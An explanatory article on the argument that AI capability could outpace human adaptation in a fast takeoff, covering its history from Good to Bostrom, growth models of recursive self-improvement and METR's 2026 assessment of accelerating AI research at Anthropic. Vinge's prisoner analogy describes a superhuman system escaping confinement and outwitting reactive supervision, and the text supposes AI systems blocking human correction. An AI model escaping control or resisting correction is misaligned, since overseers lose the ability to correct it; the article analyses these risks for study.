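# AI capability growth against human adaptation: the argument about speed behind fears of a fast takeoff

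## The argument and its terms

In writing about artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff is one too short for people and institutions to respond while it is happening. Many warnings about advanced AI rest on the possibility of a fast takeoff. That possibility depends on how fast AI systems could improve and multiply, compared with how fast people can notice a new capability or harm, work out what it means and respond effectively. If AI could far outpace the human response, even careful companies and competent governments would be in trouble, because they too need time to respond.

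A model, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large set of numbers, stored in a file, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one. All of this uses compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines compute as the processing power, hardware and computational capacity required to develop and run AI systems.

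### The four premises

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. AI systems that do AI research can raise the rate at which AI improves.
2. Operators can copy digital systems, and run them, faster than people can reproduce or learn.
3. Societies manage new technology largely by noticing harm and then correcting it, and that cycle takes time.
4. If a dangerous capability arrives and does its damage within one such cycle, the correction comes too late.

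So if AI improves and multiplies quickly enough, the usual method of making a technology safe will fail for AI.

In the loop in premise 1, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If the loop speeds up progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less, they call it an intelligence explosion. Premise 1 is a weaker claim than a prediction of such an explosion. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, and if the gains shrink every round, the loop slows down on its own.

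Copying is a separate source of speed. An operator can start another instance of a model as soon as hardware is free, and the new instance has all of the original's training, whereas a person takes some twenty years to raise and educate. Copying would therefore add to the AI workforce even if the models had stopped improving.

The human side of the comparison depends on the response lag, the time between the appearance of a new capability or harm and an effective response. Air travel became safe through a long series of such responses, as investigators studied wrecks, regulators changed rules and manufacturers changed aircraft. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this idea to many problems that an intelligence explosion would raise, including the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership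 of resources in space. It warns that the world would have to settle these problems far faster than its institutions were designed to work, with no room for "slow trial and error".

The last premise needs more support than it usually gets. A late response to a reversible harm is worse than an early one, but it can still repair the damage. The argument therefore applies only where the damage is permanent or the AI systems themselves can block the repair. Speed alone does not show that some AI systems would be dangerous in this way, through misuse or because they pursue ends that nobody intended, so that claim needs separate support. Speed removes the chance to correct a mistake. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the same point in its textbook when it says the main advantage of a slow takeoff is that developers who find a fault in their safety methods can fix it before AI becomes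 significantly more powerful.

The argument also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that the response lag stays roughly constant. If AI systems also helped people detect harms, draft rules and build defences, human adaptation would speed up along with the growth in AI capabilities, and the gap might never open.

### From Good to Bostrom

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines, once begun, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, proposed the mechanism at the centre of the modern argument.

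Good first argued from cost, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and spending a small percentage beyond that would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger, far more economical one. Good then expected an "explosive" development in science, which a note defines as far faster than had ever occurred in any science, with "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine. He also thought machines would have an advantage in communication because they could link up closely enough to act as one, while human committees had to rely on speech.

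Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) put the argument in a form close to a proof. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. It then argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

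The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Such a machine would by definition be a better designer than any person, but the definition doesn't specify how long each new design would take. A succession of ever better machines at twenty-year intervals would satisfy every step of the reasoning. An editor of the volume that included Good's 1962 essay hinted at this difficulty, adding a bracketed note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

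Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its best-known sentence calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the machines to create social problems but thought they might also solve them. He is therefore the source of the self-improvement premise and also an early doubter of the assumption that the human response lag is fixed.

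The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge later made the comparison with human speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through "what if's" in their heads. Machines that ran the same simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. He used the term "singularity" for the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working.

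Vinge also put a figure on the mismatch. He described a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of thinking for the prisoner would be about half a minute for them. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He used the example to argue against proposals to confine a superhuman system, but it applies equally to any plan in which people supervise a system by reacting to what it does. He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He also thought prohibition would fail, because each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first.

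The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the idea to a mass audience in a BBC interview aired on 2 December 2014 (AFP, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race*, 2014). Asked about the new software he used to speak, he said that full artificial intelligence would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate" and that people, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

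This statement of the argument is memorable but slightly off target. People adapt to AI by learning, passing laws and changing how organisations work, which takes years or decades, while biological evolution takes a great many generations. Comparing AI with evolution therefore makes human adaptation look hopelessly slow. The same BBC report also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". He still expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades, so he disagreed with Hawking mainly about control rather than about whether such machines would come.

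### Two measures of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and described which responses each speed would allow.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives political processes good opportunities to adapt. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People have almost no chance to deliberate, and in Bostrom's words "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends on preparations already in place. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have some chance to respond, but mostly with the institutions and tools they already have, because there is little time to build new ones. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely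 than a slow one. He based this on a simple equation that compares the effort going into AI with the difficulty of improving it.

His scale is hard to apply because both the start and the end of a takeoff are hard to identify. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. "Human level" is a poor starting point for timing one, because an AI system can be far above people at one task and well below them at another.

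Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent times, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. He expected the process to take only a few years, which Bostrom's scale would class as moderate. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about his dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the fast view.

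The two measures can differ widely. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. If people's output grows by 3 per cent a year and is 100 units in the year when AI output catches up with it, then four years earlier people were producing about 89 units and AI about 1, or 90 in all. In the year of parity the total is 200, and a year later it is about 403. World output has thus more than doubled over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

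Until parity, all the AI output in this arithmetic could come from many specialised systems, none with general human ability. If the first system with that ability appears in the year of parity and develops into superintelligence in three days, the takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure but still slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling has already happened.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. A company might spend two years secretly taking a system from human level to far beyond it, while the world economy carried on as before. Bostrom would call that takeoff moderate. If world output then doubled within a year of the system's release, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

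Both measures matter to the argument. Growth in world output indicates how much warning people get, since an economy growing at 19 per cent a year is hard to overlook. Clock time indicates how long they have once the critical period begins. It bears more directly on the claim that correction would come too late, because legislatures, courts and standards bodies take months or years to act however fast the economy is growing.

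### Rate, level, date and smoothness

Disputes about takeoff often run together four things that can vary independently.

The rate of improvement is how much better AI gets in a given time. Forecasters often express it as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The level is how capable AI eventually becomes. Progress could be very quick and stop just above human ability, or take a century and go far beyond it. Vinge made a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. The speed argument depends on both the rate and the level, because a capability has to be dangerous as well as sudden.

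The date of arrival is a separate question. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's dates passed without such a machine, which counts against him as a forecaster but does not affect his claim about what would follow once the machine existed.

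Forecast dates also depend on the level of capability the question asks about. Sarma and colleagues, who directed language models to draft most of their text, cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year difference comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use. The RAND study treats the speed of diffusion and the speed of capability gain as separate disputes. The date still matters to the speed argument in one way, because if a fast takeoff leaves people with only the preparations they have already made, an earlier arrival means they will have made fewer.

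Smoothness describes whether capability climbs steadily or leaps. Smooth growth can still be hard to manage, although people often take "continuous" to mean "manageable". In the LessWrong example, AI output grows by the same percentage every year, yet it goes from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the present in similar terms in July 2026, when he said that the singularity had begun and that it was part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. On a smooth curve, weaker forms of a dangerous capability appear before the strong form, which gives people some warning, but whether they have time to act on it depends on how steep the curve is.

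## How AI self-improvement is modelled

How steeply AI capability would climb in a takeoff depends on whether AI's growing contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The equation behind Bostrom's view of takeoff speeds was an early attempt to weigh one against the other. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives it as:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

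Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An AI that works on itself adds to the optimization power. If it adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall complains that Bostrom gives no units for these terms, so nobody can put measurements into the equation. The result also depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. Benthall shows that if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, so intelligence increases by about the same amount each year and does not explode.

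Benthall then tries to show that recalcitrance would be high, at least for prediction, which he takes to be a necessary part of intelligence. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs and updates them as data arrive. Its calculations can become more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its starting beliefs without data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system could not set off an explosion by rewriting its own algorithms. However, these limits prevent an explosion only if AI starts close to them, and he does not estimate how far away they are.

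### From research effort to growth

Recent work replaces Bostrom's terms with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. It starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how to adapt it to AI. Jones's central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) is greater than zero and represents ideas getting harder to find.

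Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology advances. Jones argued that growth had still continued because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much more directly. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research work they do per unit of compute, and suppose that they can do all the research as well as people can. The amount of AI labour is then the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

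dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Higher efficiency (A) raises it by adding AI researchers (the λ) and lowers it because the remaining ideas are harder to find (the β). If compute (C) stays constant, growth speeds up when λ is larger than β and slows down when β is larger.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β by 0.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last. The table gives results for four values, with times as multiples of the first doubling time.

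| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 107% | 13.9 | no limit |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7.5 | about 15 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 4.7 | about 5.3 |

In the last two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the curve reaches infinity at a particular date. This is called singular growth. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes this would really happen. They generally expect the model to stop matching reality before that date, much as exponential population growth stops when food runs short.

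The column for ten doublings is more useful because it gives the time needed for a thousandfold improvement. Crossing the threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 cuts that time by a little under half. Shortening the initial doubling time from six months to one cuts it by five-sixths, whatever the exponents are. Institutions could therefore have too little time to adapt even if growth is not explosive in the mathematical sense, and could have years to respond if explosive growth begins slowly.

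### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines which side of the threshold AI research is on. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, training methods and data, on a fixed amount of hardware.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, and all the later ones happen within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress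 accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson measure the returns to research by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. In Jones's model, Eth and Davidson's r corresponds to λ divided by β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.2, their r is 3 and Ord's exponent is 1.4. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold for acceleration is the same on either measure, but other values are not interchangeable.

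Estimates of r come from comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

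Forethought then adjusts these figures. Gains beyond better training algorithms, such as improved ways of using a finished model, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. That gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. But researchers made the historical gains while their supply of compute was growing, and some of those gains may have depended on that growth. Allowing for constant hardware lowers the estimate to about 0.5 to 2.

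That final range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The adjustments that produced it are large compared with the distance from 1 and rest mostly on judgement. Eth and Davidson reasonably conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, but not everyone would have reached that conclusion from the data alone.

They also calculate both outcomes on the assumption that software is doubling every month when AI first takes over all the research. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they roughly compare to the present growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. With r at 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even the slowing case would be hard to manage, because the AI would already be good enough to replace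 its own developers.

The value of r must eventually fall to zero, because fixed hardware limits how capable AI can become. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. Human ability varies widely, and they expect AI systems of this kind to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests there is plenty of inefficiency left to remove.

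### Generation time

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if each good idea immediately made every AI researcher more productive. In practice, a developer has to design an improved system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

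If each generation takes a year and squares the efficiency of the one before, efficiency that starts at 2 rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising. It is not singular, meaning that efficiency never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations can pass before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

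Ord's theorem gives two conditions for singular growth. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the improvements must add up without limit. Greatly exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, and growth is not singular even if each generation improves AI by an astronomical factor. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is about 100 years, and growth is singular even if the gains get smaller each time, as long as their total has no limit. Singular growth can therefore be very slow.

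The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a faster version in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. They then run on the faster computers and work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + ...) add up to four years, when computing speed would be infinite.

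The example stops being realistic long before then, because by the tenth doubling the researchers would have about a day and a half to design, make and install new chips. If each generation took at least three months, for example, computing speed would rise sixteenfold in the first three and three-quarter years, and then sixteenfold in every year after that. Growth would still be exponential and very rapid, but there would be no singularity.

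Ord thinks a minimum generation time of this kind is likely. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, takes months. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

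Eth and Davidson are less sure that training time would set a firm limit on the speed of self-improvement. If algorithms became thirty times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to build a more powerful model. Repeating this would keep reducing the time between generations of models. Developers could also rely more on improvements that need no retraining. Ord accepts that efficiency gains could be used to shorten training, but expects training time to stop falling at some point.

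He sketches how an explosion might then unfold. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. AI capability finally levels off as it nears some ceiling, which might be well short of the physical limits of computation. For example, neural networks might prove a limited design, or there might be too little data for skills that people cannot easily put into words. The faster exponential phase depends on each generation improving AI by a constant percentage. If each generation added only a constant amount, growth would be linear once generation times reached their minimum.

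Ord's result weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for worrying about speed. He points out that even if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

His analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise. If monthly growth rates kept rising in the pattern of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent, capability would never reach infinity, although those first months might look like the start of singular growth. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process, which cannot be determined from measurements over a limited period. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence that AI progress would accelerate, but little evidence of how long the acceleration would last.

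### The objection to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says the claim rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and he challenges the idea that growth could continue for long enough to make it true.

According to the forum post *Summary*, Thorstad holds that prolonged exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in drug and agricultural research, and that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

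One of his examples is Moore's law, the rough rule that hardware capacity doubles every two years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by investing far more labour and capital.

This example is weaker than it looks. Capacity that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times in 43 years. If the industry needed eighteen times the research effort by the end, effort doubled a little over four times, or once for about every five doublings of capacity. In Jones's model, that puts λ at about five times β. Eth and Davidson cite similar returns of about 5 to 7 for computing hardware. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers in the same proportion, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. However,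 chip companies also had to pay for factories and equipment, which more researchers would not have replaced.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. The estimates of r describe past research done mostly by people. A large explosion would need r to stay above 1 through many doublings that nobody has seen. If r fell below 1 after five doublings, AI would have become 32 times as efficient before progress began to slow. That gain might still matter a great deal to the speed argument, but it would be far less than the growth in the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad rejects.

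### Compute for experiments

In the basic model, AI labour is the only input to research. But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas in experiments. If the supply of compute is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers might have to wait for the same machines.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses whether scarce compute would limit AI self-improvement. It uses the elasticity of substitution, a standard economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and extra labour is of little use without extra compute.

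Whitfill and Wu find that, with fixed compute, the condition for an explosion depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above, below or equal to 1. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes and λ has to exceed β, as before. Below 1, they are complements, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion. At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research input has to exceed β. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and labour's share is 60 per cent, the product is only 0.36, so growth slows down.

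The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The first estimate measures how much more compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. It is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second also accounts for experiments near the frontier getting more expensive as the largest models grow. It is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes the two inputs almost perfect complements.

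Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, a quantity that needs to be measured for the second model. The favourable estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they changed how they calculated compute prices.

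The theoretical dispute, which is clearer than the data, is over whether more efficient algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments on the same hardware. In a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson argue that they do, because each experiment needs less compute. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that the same algorithms also make the largest possible model more powerful. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of that model, the number of experiments stays the same. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict large-scale results. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute, which supports Eth and Davidson's argument. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage from small experiments does not alter the condition for an intelligence explosion. To alter it, AI researchers would have to keep getting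 better at learning from such experiments.

### More labour and better labour

The model also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can equal one excellent researcher. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord, who has a related reservation, calls the process in the basic model an "efficiency explosion" because it gives the world more AI labour without making any AI system more intelligent.

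Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and lets AI improve in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to rise fast enough. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability rises, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and total AI labour does not grow.

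Tadepalli estimates returns for each, with 1 again as the threshold. His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete. He assumes that the longest tasks are the last that AI will be able to do, and he uses 96 test tasks, which may be too few, to represent the range of work in AI research.

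The figure for efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of cases.

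Estimates of efficiency growth vary more than those of any other input. The prices of openly available models suggest that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Another estimate, which counts only gains that work equally well at any scale of computing, is about 9 per cent a year. Using that figure alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. This is probably too pessimistic, since a company with fixed hardware could still discover methods suited to the scale it already has. But the lower estimate supports Eth and Davidson's worry that past gains depended on growing compute.

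Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could make an explosion less likely than his figures suggest. It also leaves out some reasons to expect one. The model would treat AI that became much better than people at choosing research directions only as more efficient, and it never allows AI to take over research completely.

### Feedback through chips

Models that hold compute constant capture only the software loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms and training of their successors. AI could also increase the supply of compute through two slower loops. In the chip-design loop, AI systems design better chips for existing factories to make. In the chip-production loop, they help develop new manufacturing processes and build and run more factories.

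These loops could matter even if the software loop slowed down. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, so that with fixed compute each doubling of efficiency takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Each doubling of compute raises the growth rate by about half, because more AI researchers can run. Growth would stay steady if compute doubled once for every six doublings of efficiency, and would speed up if compute doubled more often than that. More compute would also ease the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and Wu describe.

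The returns to hardware research have been high, but the loops are slow. A better chip helps only after a factory has made it in large numbers, and a new manufacturing process takes much longer. For a loop that lasts decades, Ord gives the example of designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on advanced chips. AI might shorten these times considerably, but each step still involves physical work that cannot be done as fast as software runs.

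Whether a takeoff depends on new chips or only on better software affects how much warning people would get. Forethought notes that most proposals for governing AI use computer hardware as the point of control, for instance by tracking who owns advanced chips or requiring safety tests for models trained with large amounts of compute. Those measures would suit a takeoff that depended on new chips, but a software explosion could happen in existing data centres. Outsiders would need access to a company's research and unreleased models to know it had begun.

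## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let an outside group called METR study its internal data for eleven weeks, including results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the most direct evidence yet that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though how strong it is depends on how researchers measure AI progress.

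### Yardsticks for AI progress

Most measures of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI scored Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at about 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158.

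The points have no natural unit. A score of 150 does not mean a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100, and a ten-point gain does not correspond directly to any amount of useful work. The index can show whether scores are rising by more points a year than they used to. Treating a larger yearly rise as faster progress assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

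New training methods can also make AI capabilities grow faster without any self-improvement loop. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial, error and reward.

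In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each kind predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. For those three, a pair of straight lines predicted the left-out data best. This suggests that progress switched from one steady rate to a faster one, whereas a self-reinforcing explosion would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

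Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called the AECI, and can include its unreleased models. Like most such measures, the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task would take a skilled person. METR estimates this time for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

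Unlike most real work, however, these tasks are well defined, need little background knowledge and can be graded automatically (METR, 2026). Companies train their models extensively on automatically graded tasks, so models tend to do better on such tests than on messier work.

METR has also been running out of hard tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, the newsletter Understanding AI noted that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The time horizon was therefore not reliable enough to show whether progress sped up during 2026.

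Both measures track research output but reveal little about its causes. Working out how much of a speed-up comes from AI also requires knowing how a company's compute, staff and methods have changed.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had access to much of that information. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

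Scores for Anthropic's models on the AECI, the main measure, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as roughly two years of the company's earlier progress in a single year. Based on this and the other evidence it saw, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

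The broader range is safer to use because the result depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure of 1.4 is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training runs ended between July and October.

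In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could also mean that capability jumped once with Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and otherwise kept rising at its old rate. The three extra models are little evidence against this explanation. They also show how far public knowledge can lag behind events, since METR dates the start of the faster trend to about a year before its report came out.

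METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

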